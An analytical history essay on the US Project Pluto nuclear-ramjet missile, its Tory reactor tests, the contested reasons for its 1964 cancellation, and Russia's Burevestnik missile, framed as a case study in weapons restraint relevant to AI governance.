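# The 1964 cancellation of Project Pluto as a case of weapons restraint

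## What Project Pluto built and what its tests showed

From 1957 to 1964, the US Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear work, ran Project Pluto to develop a nuclear-powered engine for a cruise missile. The government cancelled the project six weeks after its most successful test. Writers on AI governance, above all the researcher Matthijs Maas, cite it as a case in which a state gave up a promising weapon, and so as some evidence that states could also hold back dangerous AI. The strength of this evidence depends partly on how close the weapon came to existing. By 1964 the engineers had gone well beyond a paper study but were still years away from a missile.

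### Why the Air Force wanted it

In the mid-1950s the American nuclear threat rested mainly on bombers, which Soviet air defences could shoot down. The intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that carries a warhead between continents in about half an hour, looked like a way round those defences, but no country had flown one successfully when work on Pluto began. According to Chapman University's online history *Project Pluto*, planners wanted a weapon that could carry a heavy load of bombs, flying low enough to hide from radar and fast enough to escape fighters and anti-aircraft fire.

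Flying fast near the ground uses up ordinary fuel very quickly because the air there is thick, whereas a reactor needs only about a pound of uranium a day. Theodore Merkle, who led the reactor work, wrote in *The Nuclear Ramjet Propulsion System* (1959) that long range was essentially the nuclear ramjet's only advantage over a chemical engine of the same weight. The Air Force and the Commission gave the job to Merkle's employer, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, on 1 January 1957, according to the Energy Department's summary, *Project Pluto Studied Nuclear Ramjet Propulsion*.

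### How a nuclear ramjet works

A ramjet uses its forward motion to compress incoming air, so it doesn't need the spinning compressor of an ordinary jet engine. Merkle put the pressure at the front of the reactor during flight at Mach 3 (three times the speed of sound) near sea level at about 550 pounds per square inch, some 37 times normal air pressure. Compression alone heats the air to about 1,000°F. A conventional ramjet then burns fuel in the air. In the nuclear version, the air passes through thousands of narrow channels in a hot reactor, expands, and leaves through a nozzle at the back faster than it came in. The air also cools the reactor as it passes through.

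Two relations govern the engine:

- thrust = air flow × gain in air speed
- heat = air flow × specific heat of air × rise in temperature

The air flow in the final test of 1964 was about 754 kilograms a second, and Nevada National Security Sites (2023) credits that test with the equivalent of more than 35,000 pounds of thrust, or about 156,000 newtons. Dividing the thrust by the air flow, and leaving out a smaller term for pressure at the nozzle, gives a gain in air speed of roughly 207 metres a second. At the test's simulated speed of Mach 2.8 on a hot day, air would enter at about 990 metres a second, so the reactor would have to speed up this large flow by only about a fifth to produce the thrust.

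A ramjet at rest produces no thrust, so solid-fuel rockets would have had to launch the missile and bring it up to speed. Merkle proposed bringing the reactor to power during this boost, which would spare people near the launch point from heavy radiation.

Most of the difficulty was in the reactor's walls. Thrust rises with wall temperature, and the minimum temperature needed for flight was too hot for the metals that reactor builders normally used. Graphite, which the parallel nuclear rocket programme used, withstands the heat but deteriorates quickly in hot air. Beryllium oxide, a ceramic, withstands both heat and oxygen. It also slows neutrons well, which lets a small amount of uranium sustain a chain reaction. Its main weakness is that it is brittle. Merkle remarked that most Western technology "rests on the fact that metals yield". A slightly overloaded metal part deforms a little and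 transfers some of the load to neighbouring parts, while a ceramic part cracks. The designers had to hold the core together against air pressure, flight loads and steep temperature differences within the ceramic.

Having no crew made all this much easier. The Air Force had also been trying to build a nuclear-powered aeroplane, which would have carried more than 100,000 pounds of shielding to protect its crew. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pluto* (1964) estimated that the Pluto missile needed a few thousand pounds, as a "shadow" shield between the reactor and the electronics and weapons. The engine also had to work only once, for a day at most.

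### The missile on paper

The aircraft company Ling-Temco-Vought won the contract to develop the missile, called the Supersonic Low Altitude Missile (SLAM), in 1963, according to *Vought SLAM (Pluto)* (Parsch, 2003), an entry in a directory of American missiles. SLAM had fins but no wings, because a cylindrical body gives enough lift at such speeds in thick air. In Parsch's account, it would have cruised towards its target at about 35,000 feet and could have circled at a holding point until commanders told it to attack or abort. Near enemy defences, it would have dropped to low level and ejected its bombs upwards through hatches, one at a time, which would have given it a few more seconds to get clear of each explosion. The design allowed for between 14 and 26 bombs.

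According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the missile would fly at low level at Mach 3, about 2,300 miles an hour, as low as 500 feet and with a payload of more than 50,000 pounds. It would correct its inertial navigation by measuring the height of the ground beneath it and comparing the result with stored data on prominent features along the route. Ling-Temco-Vought had already tested the correcting equipment in flight. Commanders could recall the missile or give it another target after launch, which is impossible with an ICBM. A missile they no longer needed would be ditched at sea because it was not meant to land.

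These figures are best read as hopes. The magazine's article was friendly to the programme and assumed a vehicle of 150,000 to 200,000 pounds. One configuration in Parsch's directory weighs 60,780 pounds in total, too little to include a 50,000-pound payload. The Air Force had not settled the design when the programme ended.

### Merkle's fuel estimate

Merkle worked out in 1959 why Pluto's range would be very long but finite, though accounts often call it unlimited. Producing one megawatt of heat for a day uses about one gram of uranium, so a 490-megawatt engine burns about 490 grams a day. If the reactor needs something like 50 kilograms of uranium to keep its chain reaction going, that is about 1% of the fuel every 24 hours. A day's flight at Mach 3 covers some 55,000 miles, more than twice round the Earth.

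Fuel was thus never going to be the tight limit. Merkle expected other things to wear the reactor out first, such as waste products that absorb neutrons and damage to the ceramic from flying fragments of split atoms, and put the likely life at anything from a few hours to a few days. (Secrecy prevented Merkle from publishing the laboratory's own numbers. The 490 megawatts came from an unclassified Soviet publication of 1957, and turned out to be very close to what the full-size reactor produced seven years later.)

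The same arithmetic suggests that the missile would have contaminated the ground less than its reputation for poisoning everything beneath it implies. Merkle calculated that a typical mission would create somewhat less than 100 grams of fission products, the radioactive remains of split uranium, and that perhaps a few grams would escape, spread over thousands of miles. A 20-kiloton bomb creates about 1,000 grams in one place. Parsch, by contrast, writes of a trail of highly radioactive dust that would seriously contaminate the ground. Merkle had an obvious interest in the answer, but the laboratory later measured the leakage, and the result supports his estimate.

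### Tory II-A, 1961

The laboratory called its test reactors Tory. The first, Tory II-A, had a core about a third of the diameter a missile would need and sat on a railway car at Jackass Flats in the Nevada desert. Merkle had warned that a first reactor would probably define new problems rather than settle old ones. In January 1961, during a trial with air flow but no nuclear power, a clamp broke and the exhaust nozzle flew about 480 feet. Soon afterwards, during a rehearsal for removing the reactor by remote control, the car came loose from its locomotive, ran down the track and hit the concrete bunker at the end. The crew had to strip down and rebuild the test vehicle.

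On 14 May 1961 the reactor reached 46 megawatts, a little under a third of its design power of 160. The laboratory's *Tory II-A reactor tests. Final report* rounds this to 50 and gives the length of the run as about a minute, while Nevada National Security Sites gives it as a few seconds. The core ran at 2,580°F, 300 degrees above its design temperature.

Three stronger runs followed in late September and early October, at 144, 166 and 162 megawatts. The second met the design conditions in full and the third went well beyond them. *The Tory II-A Reactor Program* records that each run was short because the stored air allowed less than two minutes at full power and temperature. When technicians took the reactor apart, they found heat cracks in the walls of many fuel elements. There were fewer cracks than predicted in the hottest part of the core, and none had blocked an air channel. This was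 good evidence that a brittle ceramic core could survive being hot and under load, at least briefly, but it did not show that an engine would work, because everything outside the core "had no relation to flyable hardware", according to the final report.

### Tory II-C, 1964

The laboratory designed a lighter successor, Tory II-B, but never built it. It did build Tory II-C, which had the size and weight that flight required and measured about 4.7 feet across and 8.5 feet long.

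To test the reactor on the ground, the site had to supply the air that would rush through it in flight. It stored 1.2 million pounds of compressed air in about 25 miles of oil-well pipe and heated the air to flight temperature by passing it over roughly two million pounds of hot steel balls. The compressors took five days to fill the pipes for a five-minute run. Much of the trouble came from this plant rather than the reactor. Barnett (1965), in *Tory IIC Test Operations*, counted 82 major tests of the facility between November 1962 and March 1964. One series of tests revealed extensive cracking in the joints of the hot-air pipes, which took three months to repair.

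The reactor's trials began on 23 March 1964. On 9 April the crew abandoned a run because motion sensors indicated that the core was moving too much under the air flow. The sensors were faulty, and a repeat two weeks later at more than four times the flow showed no serious vibration. On 7 May a faulty pressure switch shut down one group of control rods. The other rods began to compensate, as designed, but in the excitement an operator shut down the whole reactor by hand. Barnett later concluded that the automatic system would have coped.

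Five days later the reactor ran at about 313 megawatts, under conditions that matched flight at Mach 2.8 and 10,000 feet. The full-power test on 20 May simulated Mach 2.8 at sea level on a hot day. The test took an hour, including about five minutes at full power. Fuel temperature reached 2,590°F, 90 degrees above the target. Inspectors then examined most of the air channels with a light and a camera and found no blockage, corrosion or damage, though they did not disassemble this reactor as they had Tory II-A.

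Sources disagree on the date and the power. Air & Space Forces Magazine, writing within weeks, gave 22 May, but both of the laboratory's test reports have 20 May. For the power, three figures are in circulation:

| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 461 MW | Barnett's full report of 1965, in a table of threshold values |
| 480 MW | Barnett's summary report of 1964, as the average at full power |
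| 513 MW | Nevada National Security Sites, and a magazine history of 1990 |

The lowest figure, 461 megawatts, is a misreading that others have repeated. The table lists 95% of each average, a threshold Barnett used to time how long each reading held steady. Dividing 461 by 0.95 gives an average of 485 megawatts. The air flow in the same column, 1,580 pounds a second, is likewise 95% of the 1,663 pounds (754 kilograms) given in the report's text. Barnett (1964), in *The Tory IIC Test Operations*, states the average directly as 480 megawatts. The abstract of Gregg Herken's history, *The flying crowbar*, also gives 513 megawatts, but the laboratory's reports are the better authority.

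The heating of the air provides a rough check on the reactor's power. According to Chapman University's history, the reactor heated the air from about 1,000°F to 2,000°F, a rise of about 556 degrees Celsius. Air at these temperatures absorbs about 1.15 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, so heating 754 kilograms per second would take about 482 megawatts. This is close to Barnett's average, but the inputs are too rounded for the closeness to mean much. A power of 461 megawatts would imply a rise of 532 degrees, and 513 megawatts a rise of 592, so the calculation confirms the approximate power but can't show which candidate figure is right.

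The laboratory also sampled the exhaust and found that less than 0.2% of the fission products had escaped. By Merkle's rule, the full-power run used under two grams of uranium, so the release was a few milligrams. At the same rate, the reactor would release about a gram during a full day's flight. A core that stayed hot for many hours might leak more than one that ran for five minutes. Most of the radioactive material would still be inside the reactor when the missile crashed.

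### What "working prototype" means here

The working prototypes that accounts of Pluto often mention were two reactors run on a test stand. Tory II-C, a flight-weight reactor, heated the right amount of air to the right temperature under steady automatic control and apparently came through unharmed. The reactor was the hardest part of the engine and the part sceptics had most reason to doubt.

The air came from tanks, though, rather than from an intake moving at Mach 3. The reactor sat on a railway flatcar, without the jolt of a rocket launch or the buffeting of low-level flight. Its designers had set the core's nuclear characteristics for a point five hours into its life, but it ran at full power for only five minutes. No airframe existed for it. When the House Appropriations Committee moved to cut off the money in June 1964, it noted that "no engine system or vehicle to carry it has been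 developed". Development plans had scheduled the first nuclear-powered flight for 1967, and Parsch estimates that SLAM could not have entered service before 1970.

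## How the programme was stopped, and why

By the spring of 1964, Pluto's next step was flight testing. The programme ended because the Defense Department would not order flight tests and Congress would not fund further work without them. The fullest contemporary account of those months is J. S. Butz's July 1964 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, which quotes the reports of the two congressional committees that cut the money. Butz wanted the missile built, so his article is more reliable on the sums involved than on anyone's motives.

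### The budget of 1964

The Atomic Energy Commission asked Congress for $8 million for the fiscal year starting on 1 July 1964. It wanted to run more ground tests of Tory II-C and to begin an improved reactor, Tory III. Harold Brown, the Defense Department's director of research and engineering, favoured spending about $20 million a year from the Commission's and the Air Force's Pluto budgets combined, to keep the technology "progressing".

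In late April the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw the Commission and authorised its spending, recommended cutting the request by $1.5 million. The reduced sum would pay for all the Tory II-C tests but no work on Tory III. Most of the committee's technical witnesses had said that Tory II-C would prove the engine as well as any ground test could. The committee called it "an unavoidable conclusion" that the programme should end unless the government decided within a year to flight-test the reactor.

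The committee's members had lost patience with a project that, by Butz's count, had spent a little over $200 million in nearly ten years without coming close to producing a missile. Merkle had said in late 1958 that engineers already knew enough to build a nuclear ramjet: "It is just a question of do you want it or not?" The committee was trying to make the Pentagon decide whether it wanted one.

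The reactor was successfully tested at full power on 20 May. On 11 June the House Appropriations Committee, which decides how much of the authorised money the House will provide, cut another $5.5 million and left $1 million. It saw no point in further development, because the test had "amply demonstrated" the reactor and there was still no military requirement, a formal statement by the Defense Department that it needed the weapon. The last $1 million was for "mothballing" the project until a requirement appeared, so on paper the committee was suspending Pluto rather than renouncing it. POWER's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 6*, an extract from a scathing history of American nuclear projects, reports that the New York Times called the cut "an apparent death blow".

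The programme ended on 1 July. In its annual report the following January, the Atomic Energy Commission (1965) told Congress that it had phased Pluto out because the Defense Department had decided "against pursuing a flight test objective". This is the most authoritative statement of the cause, but it does not give the Department's reasons.

Pluto's cancellation six weeks after its best test is less strange than it looks. Congress settled the next year's budget in spring and early summer, and the cancellation date, 1 July, was the first day of the new fiscal year. Pluto's funding would have come up for decision at about that time whatever the results of the tests in Nevada.

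### Why success did not save it

After the ground test succeeded in May, only flight testing remained. A failure might have kept the programme alive a little longer, because there would have been more work to do on the ground. Expert witnesses told Congress that Pluto could make no more significant progress without flight tests, and design studies of the missile were also stalling for lack of flight data. Butz estimated that flight tests would cost $200 million to $500 million, depending on how elaborate they were and how many vehicles they used. At Brown's preferred rate of spending, they would have taken 10 to 25 years to fund.

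Butz also thought that after a successful flight programme, the Pentagon would find it difficult to justify not developing the operational missile. The Air Force and the Navy both had other candidates for the next major strategic weapon, and a large development budget for any one candidate threatened the others.

Many in Congress wanted the missile. Melvin Price, an Illinois Democrat on the Joint Committee, complained that the Defense Department and the Air Force told Congress every year that they needed a low-altitude supersonic aircraft, manned or unmanned. He argued that this amounted to a requirement, whether or not they stated it officially. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, evidently disagreed. According to Butz, McNamara's Pentagon considered its ICBMs and Polaris, the Navy's submarine-launched missile, invulnerable "for far into the future", and generally dismissed improved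 systems as unnecessary and wasteful.

The dispute was several years old. POWER traces the civilian doubts to Herbert York, a senior defence official under President Eisenhower. In the summer of 1961 Brown told a subcommittee of the Joint Committee that the Pentagon had to weigh Pluto's costs, schedule and military value against other systems. The Air Force wanted $24 million for its share of the work in fiscal 1962, but the Kennedy administration proposed $7 million. The Air Force bypassed its civilian superiors and got the full $24 million from Congress.

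The Pentagon's scepticism changed little between 1961 and 1964. Congress kept the project going by overruling the Pentagon, until it stopped doing so in 1964. Neither side had proposed giving up the technology. Brown wanted to go on developing the reactor cheaply, the Joint Committee wanted to fly it, and Pluto ended because each refused to pay for the other's version. Brown's low budget may itself have been a way to avoid ever building the weapon, and some members of Congress clearly suspected this.

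### The case for building it

Butz estimated that the United States could have 100 nuclear-ramjet missiles for less than $1 billion in new money. Each would cost perhaps $5 million or less, well under the price of a B-52 bomber, and keeping one ready would cost about as much as running a missile silo. The force would have the striking power of 60 Polaris submarines, or all 950 Minuteman ICBMs then in service or on order.

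Sixty submarines with 16 missiles each carry 960 warheads, so both equivalents in the comparison imply nine or ten bombs per Pluto missile, a fairly modest number beside the 14 to 26 in Parsch's account of the design. The strategic argument is even stronger. A Soviet defence that could shoot down ballistic missiles would threaten every ballistic weapon, but stopping a missile that came in low, at Mach 3 and from any direction would require another defence, which Butz expected to be at least as difficult and costly.

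Butz's price of $5 million per missile is the weak part of his comparison. He admitted that such comparisons were perilous without detailed information about the weapon. Herken's 1990 history, *The flying crowbar*, gives a price ten times as high, $50 million each, or $5 billion for 100 missiles. Neither figure comes with a breakdown, and nobody could have priced a missile whose design was still unsettled. Even on Butz's numbers, 100 missiles would take up half of the $1 billion, and the most expensive version of the flight tests would use the other half, leaving nothing to develop a production model.

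The United States had already bought or ordered the 950 Minuteman missiles, and McNamara had to decide whether to add Pluto to them. Showing that Pluto could match the missiles was only an argument for having chosen it instead some years earlier.

### What the Pentagon had against it

The Defense Department's papers would show why it refused the flight tests. The important ones are the flight-test plans it studied in the spring of 1964, the memorandum in which McNamara or Brown turned them down, and any advice from the State Department. Neither Herken nor the later accounts quote them. The Black Vault, an online archive of declassified documents, lists six papers on Pluto, dated 1959 to 1965, but they are technical reports and a study of managing development costs, and none is about the decision. The missing papers may well survive in government files. Without them, historians can only rank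 the proposed causes by how well other evidence supports each.

Redundancy is the best-supported reason for the cancellation, because it appears in documents of the time as well as in later histories. Brown's 1961 testimony, McNamara's position as Butz reported it and the Appropriations Committee's complaint about the missing requirement all support it. Herken adds that the Air Force was already deploying the Atlas and Titan ballistic missiles, and that the Navy, which had considered launching Pluto from ships or submarines, backed away after successful tests of Polaris. Pluto would have taken about three hours to fly 7,000 miles at 2,300 miles an hour, compared with half an hour for an ICBM. Critics joked that SLAM stood for "slow, low, and messy". Some analysts also doubted that a missile so large, hot and loud could avoid detection for long.

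This reasoning held only while the Soviet Union could not stop ballistic missiles. Butz and McNamara disagreed more about how much insurance the United States needed against a Soviet missile defence than about what Pluto could do.

**Cost** was the next reason, and it is hard to separate from redundancy. The Pentagon might have accepted half a billion dollars of flight tests for a weapon it thought it needed. Brown had considered cost and redundancy together in 1961, when he asked what Pluto would add for its price.

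Herken treats the lack of a safe place to fly the missile as the decisive cause, "the last nail" in the coffin. Jim Hadley, a Livermore physicist who had worked on Pluto, told Herken that nobody could guarantee the missile would not "get away and run at low level through Las Vegas". One proposal was to fly it on a long tether in Nevada. Under a more realistic plan, it would have flown figures of eight near Wake Island, an American territory in the Pacific, and then sunk in 20,000 feet of water. A full test programme might have dumped scores of radioactive missiles in the ocean.

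Hadley was well placed to know about the test plans, but he was recalling them some 25 years later and was not one of the Pentagon officials who made the decision. Butz discussed flight tests at length in 1964 and mentioned only their cost, not their danger. This omission proves little, because an advocate writing about a partly secret programme might have left it out. The danger was real, and it fits the Commission's statement that the Pentagon had decided specifically against flight testing. It probably contributed to the decision, but no document from 1964 confirms this.

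The evidence that **danger to allies** contributed to the cancellation is weaker. The missile would have had to fly low over friendly countries on its way to the Soviet Union, and Herken writes that some military planners began to wonder whether it threatened the allies almost as much as the enemy. The expected noise on the ground was about 150 decibels, loud enough to rupture eardrums, and the designers calculated that the shock wave alone might kill people. The reactor had very little shielding, so direct radiation was also a danger. The exhaust was a smaller one, given how little the Tory II-C reactor had leaked.

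Herken does not name the planners who worried about the allies. A Nevada National Security Sites fact sheet also reports this concern, but it follows Herken's wording so closely that it is probably not an independent source. Both say that Pluto's sponsors at the Pentagon had "second thoughts", and Scientific American's *Russia’s New Nukes Are Similar to a Risky Project the U.S. Abandoned* also uses the phrase, adding "over the dangers". All three accounts may therefore rest on one source. The worry is believable, since any route across Western Europe would have raised it, but how much it influenced the cancellation in 1964 is unknown.

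### "Too provocative"

One of the most repeated explanations is that officials judged the missile "too provocative" and feared that the Soviets would copy it, but this explanation has the weakest evidence. Its earliest traceable source is *SLAM*, an undated page on a heritage website about the company that designed the missile. According to the page, the Defense and State Departments terminated the programme as "being too provocative", and many people believed that an American deployment would compel the Soviets to follow. The page puts the phrase in quotation marks but cites no document or speaker.

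Three texts show roughly how the claim spread. In the Energy Department's *Project Pluto Studied Nuclear Ramjet Propulsion*, the cancellation comes immediately after the sentence about the Pentagon's second thoughts. The Black Vault reprints an online encyclopedia's version of the same passage, in which somebody has inserted sentences between the two. The insertion includes the words "too provocative" and the fear of a Soviet copy, and it shares the phrase "against which there was no known defense" with the heritage page. The heritage page is probably the original, because it has details that the encyclopedia's version lacks, such as the State Department's role. Its date is unknown, however, so it may have borrowed from the encyclopedia instead.

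Chapman University's *The End* repeats the claim that the missile was provocative, also without a record to support it, but changes its meaning. It calls the missile provocative because of what it would do to allied countries beneath its flight path, and treats the fear of a Soviet copy as a separate reason. The same page says the cancellation came two weeks after the full-power test, but it came six weeks after.

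The phrase does not appear in Butz's article, the Commission's brief statement to Congress or Herken's history. Herken's omission is the most telling, because he was so interested in the weapon's horrors that he would have had good use for the phrase. Butz presented the lack of any defence against the missile as a selling point and did not mention a Soviet equivalent. Soviet engineers had published on nuclear ramjets by 1957, so they already had the idea, although an American missile might have given them a reason to build their own.

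The claim may still be true. The State Department could easily have objected to a weapon that would cross allied territory, and a memorandum saying so may exist. But admirers of a cancelled weapon have an obvious reason to prefer the explanation that it was too powerful over the explanation that nobody needed it. Until a document turns up, the claim is very weak evidence that the United States gave up Pluto to avoid an arms race.

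### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, less than a year before the cancellation. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. A ramjet reactor produces heat through a controlled chain reaction and does not explode, so the treaty did not forbid flying one. The American government evidently thought its ground tests were allowed too, since it ran Tory II-C in the open air of Nevada seven months after the treaty came into force. The Atomic Energy Commission described the run as a success in a report to Congress, which also covered American preparations to resume atmospheric weapons tests if another country broke the treaty.

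Some confusion may come from Project Orion, a plan for a spaceship propelled by a series of atomic explosions. The treaty banned the explosions Orion needed, and both Herken and POWER connect the test ban with the end of Orion, but not with the end of Pluto.

An indirect influence is more plausible. By 1964, according to the heritage page *SLAM*, people were coming to reject the release of fission products into the atmosphere "in any locale". Public fear of fallout had helped bring about the treaty, and it would have made reactor flights over the Pacific harder to justify. No known document from 1964 shows that the Pentagon took this into account.

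## Whether the abandonment lasted: Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile

The United States gave up Pluto without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return, and no treaty then or since has banned nuclear-powered missiles. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, lapsed in February 2026, according to bne IntelliNews' *Pentagon drafts new nuclear strategy weighing tactical weapons against Russia, China*. The United States has not gone back to the idea, but Russia has taken it up and says it flew a nuclear-powered cruise missile for 15 hours in October 2025.

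### The United States after 1964

American engineers later studied nuclear aircraft engines again but did not build any. Two MIT researchers, Hecla and Kemp (2026), mention two such studies in *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile*, the most detailed public analysis of the Russian missile. Both studies were of drones and involved the Sandia weapons laboratory. The Polish Institute of International Affairs, in *Military Application of Nuclear Propulsion*, describes research between 2003 and 2012 on a nuclear-powered Global Hawk reconnaissance drone, and guesses that the risk of a crash ended it.

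In 2019 President Trump tweeted that the United States had "similar, though more advanced, technology" to Russia's. Defense One's *Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missiles Are a Terrible Idea. Russia’s Test Explosion Shows Why* (2019) pointed out that this was wrong. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* reports that the United States is building new nuclear-armed cruise missiles, including an air-launched one now entering full production and a sea-launched one due by 2032. Both missiles use conventional engines.

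### What the Soviet Union did

The intercontinental ramjet missiles that the Soviet Union worked on in the 1950s burned chemical fuel. The more advanced one, Burya, had a cruising speed of Mach 3.1 and a range of 8,500 kilometres. According to *Soviet Intercontinental Cruise Missiles Developed in 1950s* (Afanasyev, 1993), it flew 17 times between July 1957 and December 1960, with three failures. The government then ordered its designers to "halt the work" and destroy the materials. The first Soviet ICBM was flying by then, and ICBMs "seemed invulnerable at the time". The Americans had already dropped Navaho, their own ramjet missile, and both countries were developing air defences that might stop such missiles.

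Burya's cancellation is relevant to the dispute over why Pluto was cancelled in 1964. Burya had no reactor, so nobody could have cancelled it for fear of radiation or of a reactor crashing on a city. It had also done well in flight tests, a stage Pluto never reached, so a working ICBM was apparently reason enough to cancel it.

Soviet work on nuclear-powered aircraft followed a similar course. The programme became a priority in 1955, according to *Swallow and Caspian Sea* (Garthoff 2016), a history based largely on American intelligence estimates. Late that year Soviet intelligence learned that an American bomber had flown with a reactor on board to test its shielding, and took this as a step towards a nuclear-powered bomber. In 1961 the Soviets flew their own reactor on a plane it did not power. They found the shielding problem too great, and ICBMs had also weakened the case for such a bomber.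 By July 1963 American intelligence thought the programme might have been "cut back or even canceled".

An unmanned missile would have avoided the shielding problem, and Soviet engineers already knew about nuclear ramjets, but Hecla and Kemp's history of the Soviet work includes no ramjet missile. It does include two small experimental reactors for aircraft propulsion, one of which first ran in 1974, so some interest continued after the bomber project ended. A secret ramjet project may have existed, but there is no good public evidence of one.

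This makes it doubtful that American restraint held the Soviet Union back. The Soviets had abandoned Burya, and probably the nuclear bomber too, before the United States abandoned Pluto. But the 1955 episode shows that an American flight could spur Soviet engineers on, and a Pluto missile circling over the Pacific might have done so again.

### Burevestnik: what Russia claims and what others have seen

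Vladimir Putin announced the missile, the 9M730 Burevestnik ("storm petrel"), in March 2018. NATO calls it Skyfall. Russian media date the programme to 2001, and *Russia’s Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, dates the first reported tests to around 2016. By 2019 Russia had carried out at least 13 tests, of which American intelligence and Western analysts considered only two even partly successful, according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026).

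**The 2019 accident.** On 8 August 2019 an explosion near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. Some accounts give seven deaths because, according to The Insider, two more people, reportedly soldiers, died later, probably of radiation sickness. Rosatom attributed the accident to a rocket engine's isotope power source, which draws heat from radioactive decay without a chain reaction. American officials said a nuclear reaction had occurred while a crew was recovering a missile from the seabed.

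The outside evidence favours the American account. Hecla and Kemp note that Russia's weather service reported short-lived fission products in nearby Severodvinsk, then deleted the statement. An isotope source would not produce these, and they would have decayed in a reactor that had been on the seabed for a year, so a chain reaction must have taken place very recently. Russia also switched off nuclear monitoring stations along the expected path of the plume. The accident is the best public evidence that Russia had put a reactor in a missile, but it does not show that the reactor had ever propelled one.

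Putin next announced a successful test in October 2023. Associated Press' *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (2023) noted that the Defence Ministry gave no specifications and released no new footage, and that many Western experts had doubts about the missile. Public flight-tracking data show that American air-sampling aircraft, which detect radioactive debris, moved to the region around the dates of the claimed tests in 2023 and 2025. Washington evidently expected something worth sampling, but the data cannot show whether the missile worked.

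The claim for the flight of 21 October 2025 is much more specific. Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian General Staff, told Putin that the missile had covered 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. The average speed would be 933 kilometres an hour, or Mach 0.76 in air at 15°C and about 0.8 at −10°C. Hecla and Kemp had estimated about Mach 0.79 from the movement of booster exhaust in earlier footage. The claim is therefore physically reasonable, but this does not confirm it, because anyone inventing a flight would also have chosen a reasonable speed.

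If the distance is right, the missile must have used nuclear power. The range of a jet burning ordinary fuel is roughly:

- range = speed × (lift ÷ drag) ÷ (hourly fuel use per unit of thrust) × ln(starting weight ÷ final weight)

Even on generous assumptions, a missile of this size would fly about 8,200 kilometres, well short of 14,000. This estimate assumes that its lift is 12 times its drag, that it burns 0.7 kilograms of fuel an hour for each kilogram of thrust, and that fuel makes up 40% of its starting weight.

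Outsiders most need to confirm how long the missile flew, and they have done so only in part. Norwegian officials said that a test had taken place on Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago, and that the missile had flown "significantly longer than before", but they did not say how many hours. The flight could still have been short, since a test in November 2017 reportedly lasted two minutes. According to NPR's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026), the missile flew north-east and then in loops for hours, and both Russian and Western sources described it as nuclear-powered. Russia released no footage of the flight.

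Radiation readings might have settled the matter. Hecla and Kemp calculate that neutrons escaping from the reactor would produce more than 5 terabecquerels of radioactive gas per megawatt-hour. At their estimated cruising power of 4.3 megawatts, a 15-hour flight would produce more than 320 terabecquerels. Thord Are Iversen, a Norwegian analyst who follows the tests, told The Insider that he knew of no detection by Norwegian or other international networks after the flights at Novaya Zemlya.

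This is weaker evidence against a nuclear flight than it sounds. Iversen pointed out that detection depends on the wind. Argon-41, one of the gases in question, also loses half its radioactivity every 1.8 hours. A wind of 10 metres a second would take nearly a day to carry it the roughly 800 kilometres to Norway, and less than a thousandth would be left by then. Russia probably did fly the missile for many hours under nuclear power in October 2025, but the public evidence still relies heavily on government statements.

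After the 2025 flight, Putin declared testing complete and ordered preparations for deployment. Ten months later, Russia seemed to be getting ready to test again. By 23 August 2026, satellite images showed a radar plane and two Il-976 aircraft, which track missiles and record their data, at Novaya Zemlya's Rogachevo airfield. Chartered ships had sailed to positions on either side of the archipelago's northern island in what Iversen took for a rehearsal. "Everything now seems to be in place," he told The Insider. Such signs make a test likely but don't show that it happened or succeeded. The same limit applies to the evidence from August 2021, when *Russia Resumes Burevestnik Testing* (Lewis, 2021) identified preparations at the launch site from radar satellite images.

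### A much smaller and slower missile than SLAM

Burevestnik appears to be a very different machine from Pluto, although many people assumed in 2018 that Russia had revived the older project. Hecla and Kemp measured Burevestnik from Russian publicity videos, using a workbench, a fire extinguisher and a pallet truck in the factory for scale. They estimated its weight by comparing its wings with those of 13 similar missiles. The SLAM length below comes from CSIS's *The Nuclear-powered Cruise Missile*, a commentary by Ryan Kuhns, an analyst at the American nuclear weapons agency.

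| | SLAM, as designed | Burevestnik, as estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About Mach 3 | About Mach 0.79 |
| Length | Over 28 m | About 9.5 m |
| Weight | 28 to 90 tonnes, depending on the account | About 3.3 tonnes |
| Payload | 14 to 26 bombs | Apparently one warhead, perhaps of several megatons |
| Engine | Nuclear ramjet | Probably a nuclear turbojet |
| Reactor power | About 480 MW | About 4.3 MW at cruise |

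The missile's long, only slightly swept wings and blunt body are those of a subsonic missile, which almost rules out a ramjet. At this speed, a ramjet would need a reactor of more than 50 megawatts. To fit in the body, that reactor would have to produce at least three times as much power per unit of volume as any known air-cooled reactor. A turbojet has a compressor, so it can work at much lower speeds. Hecla and Kemp think the air most likely passes directly through the reactor core, as it did in Pluto. A sealed coolant loop would keep the exhaust cleaner but add weight and complexity.

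The analysis assumes that the videos show the missile's true shape and that a reactor provides most of its power. It therefore shows how a nuclear-powered Burevestnik could work, but does not prove that the missile is nuclear-powered.

Burevestnik's closest American ancestor is a pre-Pluto design study for a nuclear-powered version of the Snark, a subsonic cruise missile. The study envisaged flights of up to 200 hours at Mach 0.9. Strictly speaking, nobody has reversed the 1964 decision, because no nuclear ramjet missile has ever flown. But Burevestnik offers the same long range and low approach that made Pluto attractive, so the claim that restraint lasted holds only if the abandoned technology is defined very narrowly.

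The smaller reactor also changes the danger because it uses less uranium. By Merkle's rule of a gram of uranium per megawatt-day, the flight of October 2025 would have used less than three grams, whereas SLAM would have used about 300 in the same time. Hecla told NPR that people near a Burevestnik test might still be at "enormous risk", and the 2019 accident, which did not involve a flight, killed people.

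### Missile defence and the return of the idea

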